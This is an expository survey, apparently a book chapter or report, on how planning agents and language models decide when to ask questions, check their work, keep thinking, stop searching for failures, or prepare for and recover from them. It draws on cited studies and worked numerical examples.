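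The last test involved reading data files in an unknown format. The agent could test one feature of the format, such as the column separator, or run its program straight away. An agent trained by trial and error always tested first, even when the penalty for running the program was small. An agent trained with probabilities inferred from the file's name sometimes ran the program without testing. It earned a reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the other agent, although its accuracy was slightly lower. Both improvements are only about 3.5%, so the probabilities changed the agent's behaviour more than its results.

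Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use Howard's formula to decide when an agent should ask the user a question. The agent estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, then works out how good its best action would be after each possible answer to a question. It asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds a fixed penalty for the user's effort, and otherwise acts without asking.

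The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, recommending flights, and shopping from vague requests. They compared the value-of-information agent with alternatives that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, let the model decide, or asked until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The agent did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task and penalty per question. Unlike a confidence threshold, the agent also took into account how much a right answer was worth. With the same penalty per question, it kept asking for longer about a diagnosis, where a right answer was worth 10, than about an animal, where it was worth 1.

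Its advantage disappeared when the penalty for asking questions was high. In the combined game of animals and diseases, Gemini scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and with 0.20 it scored −0.96, below the 0 it would have scored by asking nothing. An agent with accurate estimates should never expect to do worse than by asking nothing, so this one probably overvalued its questions. The optimizer's curse may be part of the reason, since the agent picks the question with the highest estimated value.

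The agent can also undervalue questions because it considers only one at a time. If 100 animals are equally likely, a question that rules out half of them raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%. That gain is worth 0.01, less than the penalty of 0.05 per question, so the agent would ask nothing. But seven such questions would almost always identify the animal, for a total penalty of 0.35. The agent did ask questions in the experiment, presumably because its model considered some animals more likely than others.

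Other researchers have described the drawbacks of asking in more detail. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) can send short messages without penalty, but incurs a growing penalty once a message exceeds a word limit. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) adds that timing matters on long tasks, and cites research showing that people take time to recover from a badly timed interruption. An answer is also less useful if it arrives after the agent has taken the actions it would have changed.

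### Useless checks and missed ones

Recent models still check when they shouldn't. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios about working with unreliable partners. Each scenario stated all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly.

In 74 of the scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two partners before the work began. Testing was the wrong choice in 32 of them, but Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 of those and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models ran 108 unnecessary tests in total, and 61 of these had no value even before subtracting their cost, because no result could have improved the later decisions. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

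Some models also skipped tests they should have run. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of the 42 scenarios where a test was worthwhile. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

Ordinary work can provide information too, and a precaution can hide it. In one scenario, the agent could rely on one adviser's route or reserve routes from two advisers. Reserving both had a slightly lower expected cost at first, 1.837 compared with 1.860, but it revealed only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was any good, which reduced the expected cost of the whole task from 9.282 to 8.681. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the immediate saving in 14 of 15 scenarios like this. In seven matching scenarios where the same information came from a separate audit, it bought the audit every time, which suggests that it valued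 the information but overlooked that the work itself could provide it.

Giving the models exact probabilities helped less than it had in Ding and colleagues' puzzle. In a smaller set of scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes when given the probabilities but made three new ones. The scenarios required models to plan several decisions ahead, so knowing the probabilities solved only part of the problem.

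### How often to look

Long before language models could use tools, researchers were studying agents that incur a penalty for observing the world. In *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy*, Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020) study agents whose earlier work may come undone while they are looking elsewhere. In their Marsworld environment, an agent must signal by activating beacons, lighting fires and dropping flares, any of which may go out after the agent moves on. The agent sees nearby squares without penalty, but checking anything farther away carries a penalty of 1. In Blockscraft, the agent builds a tower of ten blocks, and other agents may remove blocks it can't see.

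They prove that minimizing the effort spent on checking is at least as hard as finding the shortest plan, a problem that quickly becomes intractable as it grows. Their agents therefore use simple rules. An agent that checked only the conditions for its next action, or those and the action's immediate effects, usually stopped before it had achieved its goal. An agent that checked everything it had ever seen always succeeded but made many irrelevant checks. Checking only the accumulated results of its own actions worked just as well and took less effort.

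The researchers then varied how often the agent did this, and required it to confirm its goal before stopping, so that every agent eventually succeeded. The table gives the average cost of checking over 1,000 runs in each world, as a share of the largest possible cost:

| When the agent checked its earlier work | Marsworld | Blockscraft |
|---|---|---|
| After every action | 9.6% | 20.4% |
| Every 2 actions | 5.1% | 11.5% |
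| Every 5 actions | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Every 10 actions | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| Every 20 actions | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| Only when it believed it had finished | 15.1% | 13.3% |

Frequent checks mostly confirmed that nothing had changed. But an agent that checked too rarely kept believing it had finished when it hadn't, and then had to repair the damage and check again. Checking every five actions took the least effort in both worlds, though five has no special significance. Dannenhauer and colleagues expect that an agent should check more often when its surroundings change faster. Their figures leave out the effort spent on repairs, and including it would probably make rare checking look worse.

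The same idea is used in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Most agents get a reading of the state at every step without penalty. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (2020) penalizes the agent for each reading and lets it rely on its own estimate of the state instead. Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn survey later work of this kind in *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They give medicine and planetary exploration as fields where a measurement can cost so much that an agent may prefer to go without it.

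### Asking for help to avoid a catastrophe

To calculate the value of a question, an agent needs to know roughly what could go wrong. In an unfamiliar situation it may have no idea, and trying an action to find out could be fatal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent can't tell from its experience which is which, but a mentor could tell it.

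An agent that always asked its mentor what to do would be as safe as the mentor but would never become independent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether an agent can ask less and less often and still be almost as safe. At each step, the agent either acts or asks the mentor. Its chance of surviving the whole task is the product of its chances of avoiding a catastrophe at each step. The researchers assume that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, and that the agent never observes how risky its actions were.

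If the share of steps on which an agent asks its mentor for help shrinks towards zero, there are tasks where the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where advice about one region doesn't help in the others. For example, suppose a task has a million steps spread evenly over 10,000 regions, and an agent asks for help 1,000 times. In at least 9,000 regions it has to guess between two actions, and it will be wrong in about half of them, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. If each has on average a one-in-40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one is about one in 77,000.

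The answer changes if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn from examples. In the method Plaut and colleagues give for this case, the agent learns to predict the mentor's choices. It asks for help at random from time to time, and also whenever its situation is too different from any in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. Learning keeps the agent's mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. As the number of steps grows, the gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's shrinks to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks.

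The number of questions per step and the gap in safety can both shrink very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, then over T steps the limit on the total number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the limit on the gap in safety shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). With n = 1, making the gap ten times smaller takes about 1,000 times as many steps. With n = 10, it takes about 10²¹ times as many. These are worst-case guarantees that leave out constant factors, so a real agent may do much better, but a designer can't use them to work out how many questions to plan for.

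The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions are irreversible. The agent asks its mentor questions less and less often while its average reward approaches the mentor's, even if it never sees exactly the same situation twice. Neither result makes the agent safer than its mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use an agent there.

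## Deciding how long to think about the risk

An agent with nobody to ask and nothing left to check can still think about the risk. It can simulate its plan again, compare two precautions more carefully, or look for another way the plan could fail, but all of this takes time. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a Mars rover deciding what to do as a sandstorm approaches. The longer the rover plans, the better its decision will usually be, but if it plans for too long without protecting itself, the storm may damage it.

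### The value of another computation

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an action, which an agent should choose for its expected effect on what it finally does. In symbols, let h be the results of the agent's computations so far, and R(h) the expected loss from the action that looks best given those results. If the agent will act straight after one more computation, the value of that computation is

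R(h) − E[R(h plus the new result)] − cost.

This is the value of information from a check, minus the check's cost, with a computation in place of the check.

The agent may also go on to run further computations. Hay and colleagues describe the whole choice as a *metalevel decision problem*, an MDP whose states are lists of results. In each state the agent can compute further, at a cost, or stop and take the action that looks best. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, writes the lowest expected total loss from a state as

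V(h) = min{R(h), min over computations [cost + E V(h plus the new result)]}.

The agent should continue as long as some computation makes the second term smaller than the first. The equation has the same form as the one for an agent that can give up and incur a failure penalty D, with R(h) in place of D.

For example, suppose an agent can take a familiar route, whose chance of success it knows, or a new one that it can only simulate. Six of its eight simulations of the new route have succeeded. Hay and colleagues start by treating every success rate as equally likely, so the estimate after s successes in n simulations is (s + 1)/(n + 2), or 70% here. One more simulation would raise the estimate to 8/11 (73%) or lower it to 7/11 (64%). If a failure costs as much as 100 actions, the expected saving from that simulation, before subtracting its cost, depends on how good the familiar route is:

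| Familiar route's chance of success | Best choice now | Result that would change the choice | Expected saving, in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | New route | None | 0 |
| 65% | New route | Failure | 0.4 |
| 70% | Either | Either | 1.9 |
| 72% | Familiar route | Success | 0.5 |
| 75% | Familiar route | None | 0 |

If a simulation takes one action, it is worth running only when the familiar route's chance of success is between about 67% and 71%. Outside that range, the options differ too much for one result to improve the choice much.

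Options can also be so close that it hardly matters which one the agent takes. Suppose the agent knows that two routes' chances of success differ by a tenth of a percentage point, but not which is better. A simulation that identified the better route would remove all of the agent's doubt about which to take, but save only 0.05 actions on average. Tuisov proves that an agent choosing computations by how much information they provide can end up with an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available value.

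### Stopping too early

The full equation is hard to solve, so many agents look only one computation ahead. Like valuing one check at a time, this can miss results that matter only in combination. Suppose the familiar route succeeds 75% of the time and each simulation uses only 0.1 actions. One successful simulation would raise the estimate for the new route to only 73%, so a one-step agent takes the familiar route without running any. But after ten simulations, the new route would look better about a quarter of the time. Running all ten would use 1 action and save an expected 1.7.

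Hay and colleagues prove that whenever a one-step agent would run another computation, an ideal agent would too, so the approximation can err only by stopping too early. They also prove that if a one-step agent would stop now and in every state it could reach by computing further, stopping now is right.

Their own method considers any number of further computations, but assumes they will all concern the same option. In a test with 25 options, it did significantly better than the alternatives. The one-step agent did worse because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

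The team also used estimates of the value of simulations in a program that plays Go on a 9×9 board. The program stopped simulating when another simulation was worth too little, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against a version that used a standard method. Stopping early helped less when the program had few simulations, because it led to poor moves, and when it had many, because the saved simulations added little.

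An agent can work out a limit on useful thinking in advance. On average, an ideal agent runs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For a choice between a familiar route and one that the agent knows nothing about, it never runs more than

λ(1 − λ)/c − 3

simulations, where λ is the familiar route's chance of success and c is the cost of a simulation as a share of the loss from failure. With λ = 0.7 and c = 0.01, the limit is 18.

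Some problems have no such absolute limit on the number of simulations. Suppose the familiar route succeeds half the time, and the new one succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. A simulated success and a simulated failure of the new route then cancel out, returning the agent to its earlier beliefs. If the agent starts out considering the two rates equally likely, this happens in four out of nine pairs of simulations. When simulations take little effort, an ideal agent will therefore occasionally put more effort into a decision than the decision was worth.

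### Forecasting how a plan will improve

An agent refining a single plan needs to know how fast further thinking will improve it. A *performance profile* gives the quality of a plan as a function of the time spent on it. Profiles are most useful with *anytime algorithms*, which return a usable plan whenever the agent interrupts them.

Horvitz and Breese work out the ideal thinking time for a plan that improves quickly at first and then levels off. Let its quality after t seconds be 1 − e^(−kt), and let each second of delay cost c. The agent should stop when ke^(−kt), the rate of improvement, has fallen to c. This gives

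t = ln(k/c)/k,

which is the formula for the best security budget under exponential decay, with time in place of money. If k is 0.1 and c is 0.04, the agent should think for 9.16 seconds. If delay becomes twice as costly, it should think for only 2.23 seconds. Doubling the cost of delay always removes ln(2)/k seconds, here 6.9, which is most of a short deliberation but a small part of a long one. If c is above k, the agent should act at once.

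Real profiles are often less smooth. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) point out in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that many algorithms have a set-up phase that brings no improvement, and that others stall until they switch to a different kind of search. An agent that gave up after the first unproductive minute would miss later gains.

### Why exact answers are out of reach

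Conitzer and Sandholm show how uneven profiles complicate even a simple schedule. In their example, a newspaper company has from midnight until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much each hour of planning would save in each city. The most it can save in five hours is 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it could save 4 units by spending them all on the third. Because the extra hour changes the whole schedule, the company can't find the best one by extending a shorter schedule an hour at a time.

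Finding the best way to divide thinking time among several problems is NP-complete. This means it is as hard as the knapsack problem and many other problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. But the best division is easy to find if every extra hour on a problem helps less than the one before.

Choosing which of several options to evaluate first is at least as hard. In one example, a robot can dig at one of three sites, which may contain gold, silver and copper respectively. It gains 5 for finding gold, 3 for silver, 2 for copper and nothing for an empty hole. If it doesn't dig, it gains 1. The chance of finding gold is one in eight, and the chances of finding silver and copper are one half each. The robot has five hours for tests. The gold test takes two hours and is wrong one time in 15. The silver test takes three hours and the copper test takes two, and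 both are always right.

The robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, and if not, it should test for copper. The expected gain is 2.28, compared with 2.25 if it always tests for silver and copper, and 2.23 if it always tests for silver and gold. With three sites the robot can compare every plan, but the number of plans grows very quickly as sites are added. A third problem, choosing a limited number of tests to identify the state of the world, is PSPACE-hard in general, which computer scientists believe makes it harder still.

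These are worst-case results, so an agent can still solve small problems exactly. But unless NP-complete problems turn out to have fast solutions, no general method can quickly find the best way to spend thinking time.

Lin and colleagues prove what sounds like a more encouraging result: deciding when to think and when to act is at most polynomially harder than solving the planning problem itself. Their agent has a simpler choice, because it runs a single planning algorithm with fixed steps and decides only whether to continue. They still consider exact solutions impractical, because the agent might have to run the planner to the end to learn how much running it would help, which is too late to decide whether to continue.

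Deciding how long to think also takes time, so the agent has to decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on. Horvitz and Breese stop this regress with a formula that takes almost no time to apply. In their example with the more harmful delay, the ideal amount of thinking has a net value of 0.02, after allowing 0.01 seconds to calculate the stopping time. If that calculation took a second, the net value would be −0.06, and the agent would have done better to act at once.

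Another way to limit the regress is to do the metareasoning beforehand. In *Situated Decision-Making in Uncertain Environments*, Budd (2025) trains agents before they start work, so that deciding whether to keep thinking takes very little computation. Budd adds that methods that do the metareasoning during the task generally ignore the time it takes.

### When the world changes during thinking

In Tuisov's equation, thinking affects the world only by using up resources. Lin and colleagues dropped this assumption. At each step, their agent either acted on its current plan or waited and planned, and the world might move the agent while it planned. They defined the value of computation as the expected total cost of acting now minus the expected total cost of thinking first.

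Their planner kept an upper limit on the expected cost of each action and lowered it by simulating more journeys. The agent predicted whether another round of planning would reveal a better action by assuming that the next fall in a limit would be no larger than the last. It looked only one round ahead but repeated the calculation at every step.

The researchers tested the agent on a grid of 100 by 100 squares with strong winds. In the first world, thinking had a cost but left the agent where it was. In the second, the starting square was a trap where thinking and moving cost about ten times as much as elsewhere. In the other two, the wind carried the agent along while it thought. The table compares the expected cost of the agent's initial plan with the cost of the best plan if thinking were free:

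| World | Initial plan | Best plan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stays put, varying cost of thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Agent stays put, varying cost of moving | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Costly starting square | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Wind moves the agent, recovery difficult | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| Wind moves the agent, recovery easier | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

The results are averages over 1,000 journeys. In the first world, the agent beat every alternative at every combination of costs. The alternatives included planning for a fixed time at the start and planning at random moments, even with the best settings for each case. In the second world, the agent learned to leave the costly square before doing most of its thinking.

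The agent gained little in the first of the two worlds where the wind moved it. The wind blew away from the goal almost everywhere, so the best approach was to think for one to three steps and then go. The agent did well on many journeys, but sometimes drifted into squares it had never considered. It had no record there of how planning had helped, so it stopped to think again and drifted further. Its results were much better when the researchers added a wind along the top edge that could carry it back towards the goal.

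Lin and colleagues also tried looking several rounds ahead, which should have corrected the tendency to stop too early. Looking ahead made the results worse because their forecast errors built up over the rounds.

### Learning when and where to think

Later researchers trained agents to recognise when thinking would be worthwhile. In *Stop! Planner Time*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024) used reinforcement learning to train an agent on randomly generated problems. The agent could plan for up to 20 rounds before acting. It observed the planner's progress, some features of the problem and the penalty for thinking, and it could switch the planner between finding a rough plan quickly and finding a good plan slowly.

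In one set of problems, an agent looked for treasure on a sea floor where deeper treasures tended to be worth more. Finding a better treasure suddenly raises a plan's value, so the performance profile has jumps. In the other set, the agent drove around a race track and its attempts to accelerate sometimes failed. A one-step agent would have been little use on either. The planner usually needed more than one round to find any plan, so after the first round a one-step agent would have expected no improvement and stopped.

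The agent never knew the exact quality of its current plan, so the researchers compared the full method with two alternatives that estimated it. One used the midpoint between the planner's upper and lower limits, which took little computation but was inaccurate and led the agent to stop too soon on the treasure problems. The other tested the plan after every round, which raised the cost of thinking by 50% to 100%, and the agent learned to stop almost immediately on the treasure problems. On 1,000 new problems of each type, the full method had significantly lower total costs than both alternatives. Hiding the planner's progress from the agent made no significant difference on the race track, so the features of the problem and the cost of thinking seem to have been enough for deciding when to stop there.

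That agent did all its thinking before it set off. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) trained one that could also stop to think along the way. They tested it on two kinds of problem. In the first, a race track had two finish lines, and an obstacle might block the nearer one. The agent could avoid unnecessary work by making a simple plan to reach the place where the obstacle might be, and a detailed plan for the farther finish only if the way was blocked. In the second, a robot crossed a radioactive area and absorbed radiation while it planned, so it did best to think where radiation was low.

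The team compared the new agent with the one-step method from 2015, the 2024 agent, and agents that spent a fixed share of their time planning. They trained the learning agents on 10,000 problems of each type and tested every method on 1,000 others. They measured excess cost, which is how far a method's cost exceeded that of the best plan with free thinking. On the race track, the mean excess cost was higher than the new agent's by 37% for the one-step method, 30% for the 2024 agent, and 51% for the best fixed-share agent. In the radioactive area, it was 2.4 times the new agent's for the one-step method and 2.9 times for the 2024 agent.

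On one journey through the radioactive area, the new agent planned for four rounds at the start, moved to a square with little radiation to plan for longer, and then planned only once more on a path of about 80 steps. Removing its control over the planner's settings made almost no difference there, so most of its advantage came from looking ahead to places where planning would carry a smaller penalty. On the race track, removing that control raised its excess cost by 18%.

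Both agents need many practice problems similar to the ones they will face, and both plan with an accurate model of the world. Budd and colleagues also point out that the newer agent can't make its planner head for a place because it would be a good place to think. The agent can use such a place only if its route happens to pass through it.

### Language models that think too much or too little

Language models can also fall behind events. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) had models play three games that kept moving while the models thought: crossing a busy road, steering a snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. The games advanced one step for every few thousand tokens (fragments of text) a model produced. One agent used DeepSeek V3 to answer quickly, another used DeepSeek R1 to reason at length, and a third ran both at once,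 with V3 choosing each move based on the latest view of the game and R1's unfinished reasoning.

The scores run from 0 to 1 and are averaged over the three games. As the games became harder, the quick agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 and the combined agent's from 0.88 to 0.50. As the time for each step shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the slow agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 and the combined agent's from 0.90 to 0.58. In one snake game, the slow agent correctly predicted that eating the nearest food would end in a collision, but the snake had moved on by the time the agent finished reasoning. Cutting off the slow model's reasoning at a deadline didn't help, because an interrupted model usually produced no useful move.

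Models may think for too long when their surroundings aren't changing. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, note that longer reasoning is often unrelated to whether an answer is correct, and can make answers worse. They found signs that models can recognise a good stopping point but that the usual way of generating text hides this ability. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking as a failure of metareasoning, and adds a separate controller that keeps reassessing whether more reasoning is worthwhile.

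Like *R³-Bench*, *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports that models fail to ration their thinking across questions. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites work by Fan and colleagues in which models dividing a budget among several questions responded only weakly to how many points each was worth. An agent thinking about risk could therefore give a trivial failure nearly as much attention as a disastrous one.

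Agents may do better when they make this choice explicitly. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent decides what work to do next as a separate part of its reasoning. With three leading models on four benchmarks, it beat agents without this step in every comparison at the main budget levels. It also used more of its budget than they did, so some of the gain may have come from more thinking rather than better choices about what to think about.

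### When to stop looking for failures

Looking for more ways a plan could fail has diminishing returns, since the easiest failures to spot tend to turn up first. Software developers make a similar decision when they choose how long to test a program before releasing it. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal and Colin Mallows published a rule for when to stop testing in 1988.

In the simplest case, every undiscovered fault has the same small chance, μ, of turning up on any given day. If R faults remain, the next day of testing will find μR of them on average. Each fault found saves c, the extra cost of fixing it after release instead of before. A day of testing costs f, including the cost of delaying the release. Testing should stop when the next day's expected saving falls below its cost:

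μRc < f, or R < f/(cμ).

The developers don't know R, but they can estimate it. After t days they will have found a share of about 1 − e^(−μt) of all the faults. If that amounts to k faults, the number remaining is about

R = k/(e^(μt) − 1).

Combining the two expressions gives Dalal and Mallows's rule for this case, which is to stop once k is at most (f/c)(e^(μt) − 1)/μ.

*When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a note with the same title as their paper, applies the rule to a simulated program with 1,250 faults. A day of testing costs as much as finding five faults saves, and the estimated value of μ is 0.0192. Testing should stop after 82 days, when it has found 989 faults and an estimated 261 remain, which is also the true number. Another day would find only about five more, just enough to cover its cost. If each fault found saved five times as much, equal to the cost of a whole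 day of testing, the developers should continue until about 52 remained, which would take around 166 days, about twice as long.

A plan usually has far fewer failures than a large program has faults, and the formula breaks down for small numbers. An agent that had found nothing would estimate that nothing remained and stop immediately. It needs an initial estimate of how many failures to expect, which Dalal and Mallows's full model allows for. If similar plans have α/β failures on average, with a larger β meaning more confidence in that average, the expected number remaining is

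(α + k)e^(−μt)/(β + 1 − e^(−μt)).

Suppose an agent expects three failures (α = 3, β = 1), finds 5% of the remaining ones per minute of searching, and saves an average of 40 minutes for each one it finds. That average must account for the chance that the failure would never have happened and the time spent preventing it. Another minute of searching is worthwhile while the expected number remaining is above 1/(0.05 × 40) = 0.5. If the agent finds nothing, it should stop after 25 minutes. If it finds four failures, it should search for about 40 minutes, because the plan is probably worse than usual. If it were already certain of the average for such plans, it could not learn anything about the number remaining from the number it found, and it should stop after 36 minutes in either case.

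The rule also assumes that fixing one fault doesn't introduce another, but fixes often do. *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code* (Dalal and McIntosh, 1994) extended the method to programs that change during testing. An agent that has just revised its plan should likewise raise its estimate of the failures remaining.

Faults also differ in how much harm they do. *A cost-benefit stopping criterion for statistical testing* proposes estimating how often the program will fail in use, based on its reliability and how many people will use it, instead of counting the remaining faults. A fault that affects every user then counts for much more than one in a feature that nobody uses.

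The failures an agent hasn't found are also likely to be harder to find than the ones it has. In the program with 1,250 faults, 82 days of testing would find 79% of the ordinary faults, but only 15% of any that were ten times harder to detect. If the harder faults included the most damaging ones, developers who relied on a single average rate would stop too soon. Dalal and Mallows's paper covers several classes of fault for this reason, and an agent can similarly make separate estimates of how many obvious and obscure failures remain.

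## Preparing in advance or recovering afterwards

Even an agent that searches well for failures will miss some, and others will be too unlikely to be worth preparing for. It can still keep some actions in reserve to recover if something goes wrong. Unlike preparation, recovery takes actions only if the failure happens, but it usually takes more of them and may be impossible.

Suppose preparing costs c and prevents the failure. Without preparation, the failure happens with probability p and recovery costs r. With probability f, recovery doesn't work and the agent loses a further D. The agent should prepare when

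c < p(r + fD), or p > c/(r + fD).

For example, a van driver about to cross a mountain pass can fit snow chains in 20 minutes. Without them, the van gets stuck if it snows, and the driver spends two hours trying to free it. One time in ten this fails and the load spoils, which is as bad as losing another 800 minutes. An unprepared driver therefore loses the equivalent of 120 + 0.1 × 800 = 200 minutes on average when it snows, so the driver should fit the chains if the chance of snow is above 20/200, or 10%. The threshold would be 17% if the driver could always free the van, and about 2% if the driver never could.

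The chance of recovering from a failure can depend on where it happens. A solar-powered rover that stalls in sunlight can wait for instructions, but one that stalls in shade may run out of power before they arrive. The rover should therefore prepare more carefully for the shaded part of its route, even if a stall is equally likely everywhere.

Some preparations, like the grappling hook, make recovery easier instead of preventing the failure. The agent should divide c by how much they reduce the loss from a failure to find the probability of failure above which they are worthwhile. Suppose the driver can pack a tow rope in five minutes, and the rope would halve both the digging time and the chance of losing the load. It saves 100 minutes on average each time it snows, so it is worth packing if the chance of snow is above 5%. The chains are better than the rope only if the chance is above 15%.

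Actions held in reserve can also be used to recover from whichever failure happens. Suppose a plan has five independent weak points, each with a 10% chance of failing. Preventing each failure takes 2 actions and recovering from it takes 6. Preventing all five takes 10 actions, while recovering from the ones that happen takes an average of 3. But the agent must have enough actions left when the failures happen. A reserve of 6 covers one failure, and there is an 8% chance of two or more. A reserve of 12 reduces the chance of running out to just under 1%, and the agent usually doesn't use most of it. If all five failures share a cause, though, the agent may need 30 actions at once.

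### Waiting for a warning

The driver doesn't have to decide before leaving. Suppose the last place to fit chains is a lay-by below the pass, where the driver sees dark clouds before 80% of snowfalls and on 10% of days without snow. If the driver fits the chains only after seeing clouds, the expected cost is

20 × [0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)] + 0.2p × 200 = 2 + 54p.

When the chance of snow is 15%, a driver who waits loses 10 minutes on average, compared with 20 for fitting the chains at once and 30 for going without. Waiting is the best choice when the chance of snow is between 1.4% and 33%. Because a warning may come, fitting the chains at once is worthwhile only when the chance of snow is above 33%, rather than above 10%.

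Preparing late may take longer, but with a 15% chance of snow, the driver should still wait if fitting the chains in the lay-by takes 68 minutes or less. If it takes only 20 minutes, waiting is better as long as clouds come before at least 43% of snowfalls.

An agent that monitors the conditions its plan relies on can often detect a failed condition and replan long before the step that needs it, as Boutilier points out in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*. But monitoring generally takes effort, and some failed conditions barely affect the plan. Boutilier models the decision of when to monitor as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent can't see the true state and works from probabilities. This decision is generally tractable for a single condition, and combining the single-condition solutions gives a good approximation for several.

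### A car with exception handlers

After a warning, the agent has to choose a response. In *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, Svegliato, Wray and colleagues (2019) designed a self-driving car that chooses from a built-in set of responses as it drives. Its main decision process plans a route assuming that nothing is in the way. An *exception* is a situation that breaks this assumption, and an *exception handler* is a separate decision process for one kind of exception.

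The car has handlers for three kinds of obstacle. It immediately passes a static obstacle, such as a parked car, and cautiously passes a dynamic one, such as a garbage truck that keeps stopping and starting. It waits if the obstacle is erratic, as an animal is. If it doesn't recognise the obstacle, it hands control to the driver.

A meta-level decides which process runs. It lets the main process drive for a fixed period and then receives a signal from it, such as whether something is blocking the road. The meta-level uses the signal to update its belief, the probabilities of no exception and of each kind of exception. It then continues with the main process, starts a handler, calls the driver, or gathers more information by waiting or edging forward. A handler runs until it finishes and returns its own signal, and the cycle repeats.

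Suppose the car assigns a 60% probability to being behind a parked car and 40% to being behind a garbage truck. It waits briefly and the vehicle doesn't move, which happens 90% of the time with a parked car and 30% with a truck. The probability of a parked car rises to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.12), or 82%.

The meta-level uses four profiles of each process, so it doesn't need a model of how the process works. The profiles give the probable state of the car after the process has run, the exception that will probably remain, the expected cost, and the signal to expect. This keeps the problem small. A single model covering 30 intersections and three obstacle types, with 40 states for each type, would have had 30 × 40³, or 1.92 million, states, which was too many to solve.

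Svegliato and colleagues tested the car in simulation on a route with three obstacles of each kind and three that only the driver could handle:

| Available responses | Incidents | Calls to the driver | Time under automatic control | Route time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | – | – |
| Driver only | 0 | 12 | 51.4% | 750.2 s |
| Driver and static handler | 0 | 9 | 60.3% | 700.0 s |
| The same plus dynamic handler | 0 | 6 | 72.0% | 649.8 s |
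| The same plus erratic handler | 0 | 3 | 84.3% | 599.5 s |

Calling the driver was enough to prevent all 12 incidents (collisions or endless waits), so the handlers only made recovery faster. Each handler saved about 17 seconds per obstacle, which is close to the 16 seconds the car needed to hand over control and take it back. If a handler took 100 hours to build, it would have to deal with about 21,000 obstacles to save that much time. A fleet of cars could reach that number quickly, but for a rare obstacle it makes more sense to call the driver.

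The researchers also showed the full system working on a real road with a parked car, a slow car and a pedestrian. They proved that their car can deal with every obstacle it recognises, but the proof relies on their car waiting until the obstacle stops blocking the road, which may never happen with a parked car.

*Metareasoning Strategies to Correct Navigation Failures of Autonomous Ground Robots* (Molnar, 2024) reports that Svegliato and colleagues later applied metareasoning to safe decisions during exploration. A more recent design, *Safe-ROS* (2025), keeps a robot safe with an independent system that monitors the main controller and intervenes when necessary. Its case study is a robot that inspects nuclear sites. The designers formally verified the safety system's decisions, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prove the whole robot is safe. A full safety argument would also have to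 define which states are safe and how the robot recovers.

### Noticing that a robot is stuck

Molnar studied a simulated ground robot that often got stuck. The planning software's messages were an unreliable warning of this. The software sometimes issued "stuck" messages while the robot was moving towards its goal, and messages indicating progress while it stood still, so Molnar monitored the robot's movement instead.

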